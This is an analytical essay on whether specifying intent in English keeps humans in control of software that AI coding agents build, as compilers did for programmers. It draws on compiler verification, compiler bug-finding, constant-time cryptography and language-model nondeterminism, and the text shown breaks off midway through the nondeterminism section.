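# The compiler analogy: does stating intent at a high level keep humans in control of systems that AI builds?

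## The argument, and the ideas needed to judge it

The compiler analogy is an argument about who controls a piece of software when an AI has written it. A processor runs machine code, which consists of long sequences of simple numeric instructions, and the first programmers wrote in that form or something close to it. Later programmers write in higher-level languages such as FORTRAN or C, and a program called a compiler translates their work into machine code. Few of them look at what the compiler produces, and they don't feel that they have lost control of their programs. Since about 2023, many people in the software industry have argued that AI takes this one step further. In their view, a person can say in ordinary English what a system should do, an AI model can design it and write the code, and the person need not look at that code either.

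At its strongest, the argument runs as follows:

1. Programmers stopped writing machine code, later stopped reading it, and kept control of their programs.
2. They kept control because what they wrote in the higher-level language settled what the program did, and the compiler reliably supplied the rest.
3. AI that turns a statement of intent into a working system is the next step of the same kind, and is or soon will be reliable enough to play the compiler's part.
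4. So people who state their intent, and leave design and implementation to AI, keep control of the systems that result.

Most people who make the argument give only the history and the next step. They also need to explain why programmers kept control after the earlier change. Otherwise, the new step might resemble the old one in every visible way (less typing, more abstraction) and still lack what kept programmers in charge.

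### The basic terms

Suppose a shopkeeper wants people who spend a lot to pay a little less. That wish is the intent, whether or not anyone writes it down. A specification is a written statement of what the system must do. An informal specification uses ordinary language, such as "Orders over £100 get ten per cent off." A formal specification uses logic or mathematics: for every order total *t*, the price is 0.9*t* if *t* > 100, and *t* otherwise.

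Source code is the program as a programmer writes it. For a 10% discount on totals over 100, it might read `if total > 100 then price = total * 0.9 else price = total`. A compiler translates source code into another language, usually machine code, while keeping its meaning. For the discount, it might produce one instruction to fetch the total, one to compare it with 100, one to jump elsewhere in the program if the total is not greater, and one to multiply.

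The meaning a compiler must preserve comes from the language's semantics, the rules that determine what a program does when it runs. The symbol `>` means strictly greater, so an order of exactly £100 is charged at full price, whatever the shopkeeper intended. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) similarly defines the equals sign as an instruction to compute the expression on the right and make the result the value of the variable on the left. Under that rule, `total = total * 0.9` reduces the total by 10%, though as algebra it is false unless the total is zero.

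A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, such as 180 for an input of 200. Passing this test shows that the program handles 200 correctly, but not whether it handles 100 correctly. A proof shows by logical steps that the program meets a formal specification on every permitted input. The proof for the discount has two cases. If the total exceeds 100, the first branch runs and gives 0.9*t*; if not, the second runs and gives *t*. The proof covers every total, but it does not show whether the shopkeeper wanted an order of exactly £100 to qualify.

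A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Much of that text is source code, so a request such as "write a function that takes ten per cent off orders over £100" produces a function. *Among the Agents* defines a coding agent as a language model with supporting software around it. That software lets the model act. For example, an agent told to add the discount to an existing online shop can search the files for the checkout, edit the code, run the tests, and edit again when one fails. The builder is the AI model or group of models that turns a specification into a working system.

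### Who makes the argument

On 24 January 2023, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote on Twitter that "the hottest new programming language is English". In *LLMs are compilers*, Haldar turned that slogan into an argument that an English prompt is to C++ what C++ is to assembly language, the readable notation for machine instructions. Haldar's evidence looks modest now. Copilot, an early coding assistant, had solved half of a set of first-year programming problems from the problem text alone, and 60% of the rest after someone reworded the text. Haldar also noticed that when Copilot's code was wrong, developers tended to adjust the prompt until the code worked, or write their own, rather than debug it. Haldar admitted that Copilot still produced faulty code, and based the argument on a forecast that models would "sooner or later" become as reliable as compilers.

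The tools have improved a great deal since then. In a February 2026 post reproduced by Willison (2026), Karpathy says that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". The fullest recent statement of the analogy, *Coding agents as the new compilers* (Dash, 2026), is from the same month. Dash remembers older programmers who at first checked the assembly code their compilers produced, then learned to trust the compilers and stopped checking. Dash thinks the pattern may be repeating, with teams who direct the creation of software and never inspect the code.

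By then the idea was common among people who build with AI. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, published in December 2025 by the security company Trail of Bits, reports on an invitation-only conference of AI engineers in New York. Many attendees believed that developers would soon never need to look at code again, and several defended this belief with the story that an old guard resisted C forty years ago because it gave them less control than assembly did. In *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL*, the MIT computer scientist Adam Chlipala calls one version of the view orthodox in Silicon Valley. In this version, code now takes so little effort to produce that people can routinely throw all of it away and regenerate it from improved requirements. Chlipala accepts this but thinks the requirements can't be in English.

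People often conflate two claims, that nobody needs to read what the AI produced and that the person who stated the intent controls the result. Reading the code is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A shopkeeper who has never seen the code inside the till may still control it well if the discount can be set, the receipts show what customers paid, and the supplier fixes faults. A customer who has read every line of a supplier's program has no control over it if the supplier ignores them.

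In Dash's account, people stop reading code, but they still write the specifications, supply the context, pay for enough redundant attempts that some can fail, and enforce tests, including human tests with "a named, accountable party". In March 2026, Slashdot's *Will AI Force Source Code to Evolve* reported a more radical suggestion from Stephen Cass, an editor at IEEE Spectrum, who asked whether AI might skip high-level languages. Cass conceded that programs would then be "inscrutable black boxes" and proposed dividing them into units that people could test. Both writers replace reading code with other measures, including testing, and neither thinks that giving up reading gives anyone control by itself.

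Boris Cherny of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said in September that production code written by Claude should meet a higher standard than code written by a human (quoted in Willison 2026). To enforce that standard, he says, Anthropic uses many tests, automated code and security reviews, and daily runs of fuzzers, which are programs that bombard a system with unusual inputs. Programmers also test compiled programs, but mostly to catch their own mistakes. Anthropic must also catch the mistakes Claude makes when it translates intent into code. Trail of Bits explains that a language model, unlike a compiler, comes with no guarantee that the translation preserves meaning.

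### Automatic programming before AI

In the 1950s, "automatic programming" was the usual name for what people now call assemblers and compilers, and it raised much the same hopes as today. According to a 2013 review in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, the phrase meant languages in which scientists and other users, not only specialists, could write programs, rather than programs that wrote themselves. IBM's FORTRAN team, which began work in 1954 and described its finished system in 1957, wanted a programmer to specify a numerical procedure in something like mathematical notation and get back an efficient program. By 1962, a conference report recorded, with some scepticism, the idea that managers could now do their own programming.

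David Parnas, a software engineer, argued in December 1985 that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time. He made the point in an essay on why nobody could build trustworthy software for the American missile-defence programme. The oldest paper on automatic programming that Parnas knew, by Saul Gorn in the 1940s, described an assembler, in which the programmer wrote a short code such as CLA and the computer punched the right holes in a paper tape. Later, people used the term for programming in FORTRAN and ALGOL.

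Supporters of the analogy can say this helps their case, since it makes English the next language in a long series. Parnas meant that little had changed. If the specification describes a procedure, then writing it "is really writing a program". If it describes only the desired result, people make mistakes in it just as they do in programs. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, adds the later cases of COBOL, the fourth-generation languages of the 1980s and the diagramming tools of the 1990s, each of which somebody expected to end source code. It concludes that a prompt precise enough to leave the AI nothing to guess would itself be source code. That seems right, but it proves less than Thoughtworks wants, because the shopkeeper can leave the AI some things to guess. The prompt doesn't have to specify how the program stores the total, though perhaps it does have to specify whether £100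 counts as "over £100". It remains unclear whether a person can tell in advance which gaps are harmless.

The history also only partly fits the conference story about the old guard. *Agentic Coding* (Rizvi-Martel, 2026) likewise compares today's mistrust of coding agents with the mistrust that met earlier layers of abstraction. In *Programming in America in the 1950s* (Backus, 1976), John Backus, who led the FORTRAN team, described the programmers of the early 1950s as a "priesthood". They thought it foolish to imagine that a mechanical process could perform the feats of invention that an *efficient* program required, and they disliked the prospect of anyone at all being able to program. FORTRAN's fast code showed that sceptics can be wrong about how well a machine can write programs. But that has little bearing on whether the machine does what its user meant, which the priesthood, on Backus's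 account, was not disputing.

Compilers also took over less of the work than AI does now when it builds a system. In *Automatic Coding for Digital Computers* (1955), Grace Hopper, who directed programming research at a computer manufacturer, divided every problem into six stages: analysis, programming, coding, debugging, production running and evaluation. She said the computer could not assist with the analysis. Ten years later the industry analyst Willis Ware made a similar point, quoted by the historian Nathan Ensmenger in *Letting the "Computer Boys" Take Over* (2003). Ware wrote that no improvement in languages would shorten the thinking, and that analysing and defining the problem took at least half of all programming hours. The makers of FORTRAN and COBOL had hoped to do without skilled programmers, but the languages raised those programmers' status by freeing them for design.

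That division of labour has gone. People who work with coding agents often draft even the specification with a model, as Dash observes, and the model then does the design. Programmers in 1957 stayed in control partly because they still made all the decisions about what a program should do and most of the decisions about how it should do it. Anyone who applies the argument to AI has to show that people stay in control when they also hand over many of those decisions.

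### What control means

When the conference-goers said that C gave programmers less control than assembly, they were right in one sense. An assembly programmer chooses which of the processor's storage slots holds a number, and a C programmer normally leaves that to the compiler. Few people mind, because the choice seldom affects anything they care about. The control that matters is control over how the system behaves, and it has three parts. The person who states the intent:

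- settles how the system behaves where it matters;
- can find out when it behaves otherwise;
- can have it corrected.

The FORTRAN paper contains an example of all three. After a one-day course and some time with the manual, a programmer spent four hours writing a job as 47 FORTRAN statements. The compiler turned them into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The programmer ran the program, saw that the output was wrong, and traced the fault to one of the 47 statements by studying the output, without looking at the contents of the machine's memory. The programmer rewrote that statement and recompiled the program, which was then correct. The programmer estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus debugging. Backus and colleagues chose the case themselves and warned that such a selection is seldom a good measure of a system's usefulness, but it does show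 a person in control of about 1,000 instructions that nobody had read.

High-level languages kept programmers in control because programmers could recognise a wrong answer, the fault lay in a statement they had written, and changing that statement changed the program to match. When an AI builds the system, any of these conditions may fail even if the others hold. An AI building a shop's checkout may let a discount combine with a voucher, a case that the shopkeeper never settled. If the shopkeeper looks only at the week's takings, nobody will notice the mistake. When someone does ask for a repair, the AI may fix the voucher problem but also change the delivery charge.

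Compilers did not deliver all three parts at first either. In October 1962 the magazine Datamation printed a discussion among programming experts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. One of them, Richard Clippinger, praised the new languages because users who wanted a change recompiled the source instead of patching the machine code. He said the source was therefore always an accurate document of the running program, and "you know exactly what that program does". Another participant, Ascher Opler, described an installation where this had failed. Its COBOL programmers, who knew little about the machine, wrote programs that would not run once compiled. They had to call in a second team to patch the machine code by hand, and the installation ended up using both teams full time on COBOL. The COBOL programmers could see that something was wrong, but they needed people who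 still read the compiler's output to fix it.

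## What a compiler guarantees, and why programmers stopped reading its output

The COBOL installation that Opler described needed two teams because its programmers couldn't rely on their compiler. Programmers can ignore machine code only if it does what their source code means. That condition is harder to define than it looks, and the computer scientist Xavier Leroy had to define it to prove a compiler correct in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*. The compiler, CompCert, translates a large part of the C language into machine instructions for the kind of processor found in aircraft.

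### A definition of faithful translation

Leroy defines an observable behaviour, *B*, as everything the outside world can see of one run of a program. It consists of the inputs the program takes, the outputs it produces, and whether it stops, runs for ever, or "goes wrong", which means attempting something that could crash it, such as reading past the end of an array. The notation S ⇓ B means that the source program S can run with behaviour B, and C ⇓ B means the same for the compiled code C.

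The obvious definition of a correct translation is that both programs have exactly the same behaviours:

for every B: S ⇓ B if and only if C ⇓ B

Leroy rejects this as too strong. C doesn't fix the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression, so if `f()` prints "a" and `g()` prints "b", then `f() + g()` may print "ab" or "ba". The source allows both behaviours, but the compiled code normally has only one because the compiler has picked an order. Compilers may also remove unnecessary work, such as a division whose result is never used. If that division was by zero, the compiled code runs normally where the source would have gone wrong. A definition that ruled out either of these changes would rule out every practical compiler.

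The definition that works is weaker:

if S is safe, then for every B: C ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B

A source program is safe if it cannot go wrong. Semantic preservation means that the compiled code of a safe program can do only what the source allows. If the source allows several behaviours, the compiler may choose among them.

If S can go wrong, the definition requires nothing of C. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) count 191 kinds of "undefined behaviour" in the 1999 standard for the C language, meaning situations in which the standard places no requirement on what the program does. One of their examples comes from Native Client, Google's system for running untrusted code safely. After a routine tidying of the source, the program evaluated `1<<32` on a machine with 32-bit integers, which the standard leaves undefined, and the compiler turned a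 safety check into an instruction that does nothing. The programmers obviously wanted the check to run, but the compiler had translated the program correctly. Compilers preserve the meaning that the language's rules give to the source, and only for programs that follow those rules. Trail of Bits therefore credits them with too much when it describes a compiler's one job as preserving the programmer's "semantic intent".

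### Why the guarantee covers every specification

Semantic preservation is useful because it carries over requirements that the compiler's developers never knew about. Let *Spec* be any specification that accepts some observable behaviours and rejects others. A program meets Spec if it is safe, meaning it never goes wrong, and Spec accepts all its behaviours. Suppose the source program S meets Spec. Since S is safe, semantic preservation guarantees that every behaviour of the compiled code C is also a behaviour of S. Spec accepts all of S's behaviours, and none of them involves going wrong, so C meets Spec too.

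This argument holds whatever Spec requires. If a programmer has proved that the source code of a shop's checkout charges 0.9*t* on every total *t* over £100, the same is true of the machine code, and nobody has to read it to check. Another shop with a different discount gets the same guarantee from the same compiler. The best justification for no longer reading compiler output is that whatever programmers have established about the behaviour of their source also holds for the output.

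Machine code doesn't show which behavior is guaranteed. A programmer who reads it and finds that it always prints "ab" learns only which order the compiler picked this time. The next version of the compiler may pick the other order and still be correct.

### Why correct steps add up

A compiler rewrites a program in passes, each bringing it a little closer to machine code. CompCert, as Leroy describes it, has 14 passes and 8 intermediate languages. Leroy could prove semantic preservation for each pass separately, because if every pass preserves the program's meaning, the whole sequence does too.

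Suppose one pass turns S into an intermediate program I, the next turns I into C, and both preserve semantics. If S is safe, every behaviour of I is a behaviour of S, and none of those goes wrong, so I is safe too. The next pass's guarantee therefore applies, and every behaviour of C is a behaviour of I, and hence of S. The same reasoning works for a chain of any length, so 14 correct passes give the same guarantee as one. If each pass were instead right only 99% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of 14 would be right only about 87% of the time.

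Leroy proves a single pass correct by comparing how the original program runs with how the program produced by the pass runs. Each step of the original must match one or more steps of the new program that have the same inputs and outputs, and some relation between the two programs' states must hold before and after every step. Finding the right relation is the hard part. For example, one pass, register allocation, takes a program with any number of temporary variables and assigns each variable to a location, either one of the processor's few storage slots or a place in memory. Leroy requires a variable and its location to hold the same value only while the program might still read that value, because two variables often share a location at different times. This relation holds at the start and every kind of instruction preserves it, so the two programs produce the same outputs.

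CompCert's source and target languages are deterministic, so a program has exactly one behaviour for given inputs. This lets Leroy prove an equivalent but easier statement, that the compiled code behaves as the source does whenever the source doesn't go wrong. The development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines, three quarters of them proof, in Coq, a program that checks proofs mechanically. On a small set of test programs, code compiled by CompCert ran about 12% slower than code compiled by GCC, a widely used free compiler, at its second level of optimisation.

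The theorem covers only the programs that CompCert compiles successfully. A verified compiler may stop with an error message, but it never silently produces the wrong code. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, though it would be useless.

### One line of C, translated into Python

To support its objection that language models offer no such guarantee, Trail of Bits uses a C function that adds one to a number:

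`int increment(int n) { return n + 1; }`

Trail of Bits asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate this into Python. All three produced the same function, which also returns `n + 1`. Trail of Bits concludes that the translation changed the meaning and that none of the models detected the change.

Leroy's definition lets us check this. An `int` in C usually has 32 bits, so the largest value it can hold is 2,147,483,647. Python's integers have no upper limit, so the Python function returns 2,147,483,648 when given 2,147,483,647. That result doesn't fit in a 32-bit `int`, and what the C program does then depends on which definition of C is used.

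The C standard leaves the overflow undefined. According to GNU's *Basics of Integer Overflow*, the program can then do anything, and may start to misbehave before it reaches the overflow. A C program that calls `increment` on 2,147,483,647 is therefore not safe, and semantic preservation requires nothing of its translation. The two functions agree for every smaller `n`, so the Python version preserves the semantics of standard C.

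The result is different under CompCert, whose manual defines overflow as reducing the exact answer modulo 2³² to fit the integer type. The C program is therefore safe and has exactly one allowed result, 2,147,483,648 − 4,294,967,296 = −2,147,483,648. The Python function returns 2,147,483,648, so it does not preserve the C program's semantics.

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) explains that GCC users can set a command-line switch to choose how the compiler handles overflow. One setting makes overflow wrap round to a negative number, and another normally makes it stop the program. If neither is set, GCC may assume that overflow never happens.

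| Rules for the C source | `increment(2147483647)` in C | Does the Python version preserve the semantics? |
|---|---|---|
| C standard | Undefined: anything may happen | Yes |
| CompCert | −2,147,483,648 | No |
| GCC with `-fwrapv` | −2,147,483,648 | No |
| GCC with `-ftrapv` | The program normally stops | No |

The assumption that overflow never happens can have odd results. Yang and colleagues found versions of GCC and two other compilers that treated `(x+1)>x` as true for every `x`, although the same compilers made the largest integer plus one equal to the most negative integer. Until recently a C programmer had no way of writing the intended meaning next to the variable. LLVM's *Clang Release Notes* for version 23.1 list an experimental feature that does this, by marking a type as one that wraps or one that stops the program. (LLVM is a toolkit on which many compilers rest, and Clang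 is its compiler for C.)

By the rules of standard C, then, the three models translated the function correctly, so the example doesn't show what Trail of Bits wanted it to show. Nor does it show any effect of randomness, since all three gave the same answer. It does show that nobody can judge whether a translation is faithful until someone has specified what the source means. Trail of Bits comes close to admitting this when it remarks that an exact translation is impossible without knowing what the C programmer expected to happen on overflow. But a C compiler doesn't have that information either. It follows the standard, and a programmer who counted on wrapping without saying so could get unexpected behavior from GCC just as easily as from Claude.

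The general objection still holds without its example. A CompCert user knows before compiling that the result will be faithful, whereas somebody had to work out afterwards that the three models' results were. That was possible because the C standard covers the case of the largest integer, even if only to declare it undefined. The shopkeeper's "ten per cent off orders over £100" has no standard to settle such cases.

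### How often compilers are wrong

Almost nobody uses a verified compiler. The compilers that programmers stopped checking have no proof behind them, and they contain bugs.

Yang and colleagues looked for these bugs with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program avoids all the undefined behaviours, and its output does not depend on choices that the standard leaves to the compiler. It ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the numbers. If two differed, at least one compiler was wrong, usually the one in the minority. The method works only because C has a definition that determines the correct output. An English request has no such definition, so two AI builders can produce quite different checkouts from it and both be right.

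In three years the researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested, including several that companies used for safety-critical devices, crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. The version of GCC that came with one release of Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a three-line function so that it evaluated 1 as greater than 255. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which holds up a release until someone fixes the bugs.

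CompCert was among the 11, and one version compiled `-1 <= (1 && x)` to give 0 when the right answer is 1. That bug and five like it were in the front end, which reads the C source and which the proof didn't yet cover. Two more came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. Csmith found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's optimising passes, though it found bugs in those of every other compiler. The researchers spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert and could find no wrong-code errors in the version under development in early 2011.

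John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later repeated the test on newer versions. A million random programs exposed no problem in CompCert 2.0 and one wrong-code bug in GCC. Another million, with CompCert 2.1 performing a difficult new optimisation, exposed no problem in CompCert, GCC or Clang. No failures in a million trials means, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about three in a million for programs of this kind. But GCC and Clang ran with their optimisers off, and Regehr expected that they would have miscompiled a few of the million with the optimisers on. He also noted that nobody really cares about random programs. Bugs matter when they affect the programs people actually write, and counting failures on random programs doesn't measure that directly.

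Researchers are still finding compiler bugs. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FeatureFuzz*, used language models to extract features from old bug reports and combine them into new test programs. After a 72-hour run, they reported 122 bugs in GCC and LLVM, of which developers have confirmed 106. The tool detects bugs by watching for compiler crashes, which are less worrying than a compiler silently producing a faulty program, because the programmer notices the crash and has no faulty program to run.

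Testing elsewhere has also found many silent errors. In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit* (2026), the compiler engineer Justin Lebar describes letting AI models write a random tester for the compiler for NVIDIA's graphics chips. Within three days the tester had found 40 programs that the compiler translated wrongly, and a week later about 80, though some probably share a cause. Lebar then had groups of 50 AI agents read LLVM's source code, and they reported almost two bugs a minute for ordinary PC processors. Agents sometimes report bugs that aren't there, and Lebar had checked only about 30 of these reports. One of the 30 was alarming because it showed that LLVM could split a single indivisible write to memory into two, which would corrupt data on the rare occasions when another part of the program read that memory between the two writes.

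Supporters of the compiler analogy can reasonably point out that programmers stopped reading machine code while their compilers still had hundreds of undiscovered bugs. Perfection can't have been the condition for stopping, so it would be unfair to demand it of AI. But a compiler bug is well defined. Once someone shows that the output departs from the language standard, the compiler is clearly at fault, and a single fix corrects the translation of every program compiled afterwards.

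Proof doesn't remove all need for trust. Leroy lists what CompCert's users still have to trust, known as the trusted base: the formal definitions of C and of the processor, the parts of the compiler without proofs, the tools that turned the proved compiler into a running program, and Coq itself. In *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, Rinard (2026) tested part of the trusted base of Axon, a compiler that a coding agent had written under human supervision, along with machine-checked proofs of its correctness. Rinard's system generated 8,200 short random sequences of machine instructions, ran each on a real processor and on the formal model of the processor that the proofs rely on, and compared the results. The tests exposed a defect in 82% of cases.

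All these failures came from a few mistakes in two parts that the proofs assumed were correct: the model of the processor and the code that prints the final instructions. For example, the model compared fractional numbers as if they were integers, which put negative numbers in reverse order. The proofs were valid, but they partly described a processor that behaves differently from the real one. Rinard aimed the tests at these unproved parts, so the 82% doesn't measure how often Axon would have compiled ordinary programs wrongly. After an agent made five repairs, 4,600 new tests found no failures.

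### What compilers don't preserve

Semantic preservation covers only observable behaviour. Leroy's list includes the program's inputs and outputs, and whether it stops, runs forever or goes wrong. It doesn't include running time, memory use or power use, so a compiler could make every program a thousand times slower and still be correct by this definition.

Usually that only costs money, but in cryptography it can give away a secret. If a program takes slightly longer when some digit of a secret key is 1 than when it is 0, an attacker who times it often enough can work out the key. Cryptographers therefore write "constant-time" code, which performs the same operations whatever the secret is. Suppose a function must return `x` if a secret bit is 1 and `y` if it is 0. The natural way to write it is `if (bit) return x; else return y;`, but then the processor takes a different path in each case.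 The constant-time version first builds a mask, a number whose binary digits are all ones if the bit is 1 and all zeros if it is 0, and then computes:

`(x & mask) | (y & ~mask)`

The `&` keeps the digits of a number where the mask has ones and clears the rest, `~` swaps ones and zeros, and `|` combines the two halves. The result is `x` when the mask is all ones and `y` when it is all zeros, and the processor does the same work in both cases.

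A compiler can undo this and remain correct. One LLVM pass that simplifies arithmetic recognises this pattern and replaces it with a general instruction to select one of two values. A later pass turns that instruction into whatever suits the processor, which on some processors is a branch, like the `if` that the cryptographer avoided. *Breaking Bad* (Schneider, Lain and colleagues, 2024) reports this in HACL*, a cryptographic library whose source code had been formally verified to be free of such leaks. For two types of processor, certain versions of LLVM inserted the branch at every optimisation level except the lowest.

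The researchers built eight well-known cryptographic libraries with many versions of GCC and LLVM, for six types of processor, which produced 5,716 working compiled programs. They ran each routine with different secret keys and recorded which instructions it executed and which memory addresses it used. In 7.5% of the programs, the compiler had made the path through the code depend on the key, and in 6.4% it had made the memory addresses depend on the key. Not all of these leaks would help an attacker, and the less common processors were worse affected. The researchers may also have missed some leaks, because they recorded only eight runs of each routine.

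The proof about HACL*'s source code did not carry over to the machine code. This doesn't contradict Leroy's argument, in which a Spec can only accept or reject one observable behaviour at a time. Observable behaviour excludes timing, and including it would not be enough, because constant time is defined by comparing runs with different secrets.

Cryptographers who wanted control over timing had two unattractive options: write machine instructions by hand for every type of processor, or write careful C and inspect the output now and then. Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025) describes a better one, a new operation called `__builtin_ct_select`. It chooses between two values just as the mask does, but it also tells the compiler that the choice must take constant time, which every later pass has to preserve. Trail of Bits wants to make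 timing part of what the source code means. The work is slow, and Alexandre (2026), in *Native ct.select support for ARM64*, was still revising the patches in late May. Until a language can express a property, the compiler can remove it, even if programmers have proved that their source has it.

### How programmers came to trust compilers

Programmers stopped reading compiler output decades before anyone had a proof like Leroy's. According to an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly, early compilers were unreliable, especially when they optimised. Each manufacturer had its own compiler with its own quirks and extensions, and assembly code remained the "court of last resort" when a program didn't work. Programmers read the output then because they had no other way of finding out what their program would do.

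Before language standards, what a program meant depended on the compiler that translated it. Standards gave source code a meaning that didn't depend on any one compiler, so a programmer who got a strange result could look up the rule and find out whether the program or the compiler was at fault. According to O'Reilly's essay, the cause is now usually the programmer's misunderstanding of the language. Compiler developers are still settling differences in unusual cases. Until version 23.1, Clang differed from GCC on which of two nested loops a program should leave if the instruction to leave appeared inside the inner loop's condition.

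A standard also gives testers something to test against. Companies sell test suites that check whether a compiler conforms to the C standard, and compiler developers keep large suites of their own. These suites caught many bugs, but Yang and colleagues considered them inadequate by themselves. Random programs exposed dozens of bugs in GCC that its own suite had missed, even though they ran little new code. The suite ran 75.1% of the compiler's lines, and adding 10,000 random programs raised that only to 75.6%.

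Users found many of the rest. At least eight times, a programmer working on an ordinary application reported a wrong-code bug that Csmith had already found. Heavy use seems to matter more than simplicity for a compiler's reliability. Yang and colleagues found that TCC, which has far fewer users than GCC or LLVM, was much buggier than either, although it is small and hardly optimises and so should be easier to get right. The same pattern would explain why programmers who stick to common features rarely meet a compiler bug, while those who write operating systems or choose unusual settings meet them fairly often. It may also partly explain why Schneider and colleagues found more leaks on less common processors.

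Use and testing were so effective for compilers in large part because the language standard let anyone, with any program, prove that the compiler was wrong. AI builders also have many users, and people can write test suites for them, but a user who is unhappy with what an AI built from an English request often can't prove that the AI was wrong.

Where a miscompiled program could be catastrophic, a compiler's good reputation isn't enough. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes how the French company Framatome produces the software that shuts down nuclear reactors. Engineers draw a diagram of connected blocks, each of which does something simple, such as adding two signals. One program turns the diagram into C, and the CompCert compiler turns the C into machine code. The engineers are not allowed to intervene in between. Nuclear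 regulators and technical safety bodies broadly agree that each translation tool needs convincing evidence that it preserves the meaning of what it translates, and that its output must also be thoroughly checked.

CompCert's proof is the evidence that the second translation is correct. For the first, Framatome wrote a separate checker that shares no code with the translator, so the two are unlikely to contain the same mistake. The checker compares every block and connection in the C code with the diagram. If one block feeds another, the first must run before the second, but the checker accepts either order for unconnected blocks. Leroy's definition allows the same freedom, and here it applies to a system that protects a reactor. Berard and Kreckel still don't expect these checks to replace testing of the complete system. The proof and the checker establish that the machine code matches the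 diagram, but the diagram itself may be wrong.

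## Whether it matters that the AI gives a different program each time

The most common objection to the compiler analogy is that language models, unlike compilers, are not deterministic. A compiler always turns the same source code into the same machine code, but an AI can write a different program each time it gets the same request. Rizvi-Martel, who otherwise favours the analogy, calls this the one fundamental difference between coding agents and every earlier layer of abstraction. Rizvi-Martel argues that once programmers have checked that a compiler works, they can trust it on new programs because its behaviour is fixed, whereas each request to an agent is "a new roll of the dice".

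### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation is deliberate. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, software turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw then picks the next token. A setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token *i* has score *sᵢ*, then:

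probability of token *i* = exp(*sᵢ*/*T*) / (the sum of exp(*sⱼ*/*T*) over all tokens *j*)

Suppose a model is writing the code for the shop's discount and has written `if total`. At temperature 1 it might give `>` a probability of 90% and `>=` a probability of 10%, so one in ten versions of the checkout would give the discount to orders of exactly £100. At temperature 0.5, `>` becomes 81 times as likely as `>=`, up from 9 times. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score.

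Temperature zero should therefore make a model deterministic, but usually it doesn't. In September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. According to the company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

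The cause is rounding. Computers store fractional numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums. A server handles many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it divides up those sums and therefore the order of addition. If two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token. The server is deterministic, in that the same set of requests gives the same answers, but no user controls what other people are asking at the time.

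Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts then came out identical. The change slowed a test job on a smaller model from 26 seconds to 42. Engineers have since reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes an optional deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running models, with an average slowdown of about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) found that one request that needs a repeatable answer forces its whole batch through the slower calculations, which cut the server's output by 56%.

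The latest fix adds little delay. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that many of the fast calculation routines already give the same result for any batch, and that results vary because the server switches between routines as the batch changes. Their system chooses the routines in advance and keeps to them. On two open models, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as an ordinary server, while existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. They also found that, on an ordinary server, changing only the load changed the model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

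Other sources of variation are harder to remove. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a model's answers also depend on the number and type of processors running it. Companies update their models and tools, sometimes without asking users. During the experiments for *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), the coding agent Qwen Code updated itself in the middle of a repair task, and Claude Code updated itself without notice. Agents also read files, web pages and databases, which change between runs.

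Small differences grow as an agent works. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts by agents to fix real bugs in open-source projects. Two attempts at the same bug often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and ended in quite different solutions. The study used three open models that are weak by current standards, and newer models seem steadier. When *EvoWeb* (2026) repeated a whole test of web programming three times, Claude Fable 5's grade had a standard deviation of only 0.004, against about 0.025 for two older Claude models. But a model can have a steady average and still succeed at different tasks each time.

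### Repeatable is not the same as right

Isaac Van Doren rejects the compiler analogy but thinks nondeterminism is a bad objection to it. In *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, Van Doren imagines a compiler that randomly chooses which of the processor's storage slots, called registers, will hold each value. Compiling a program twice would almost certainly produce two different files, but both would do what the source code specifies, so the compiler would be as useful as before. Leroy's definition of a correct compiler supports this, because it doesn't require the compiler to make the same choice every time, and the choice of register isn't part of the observable behaviour.

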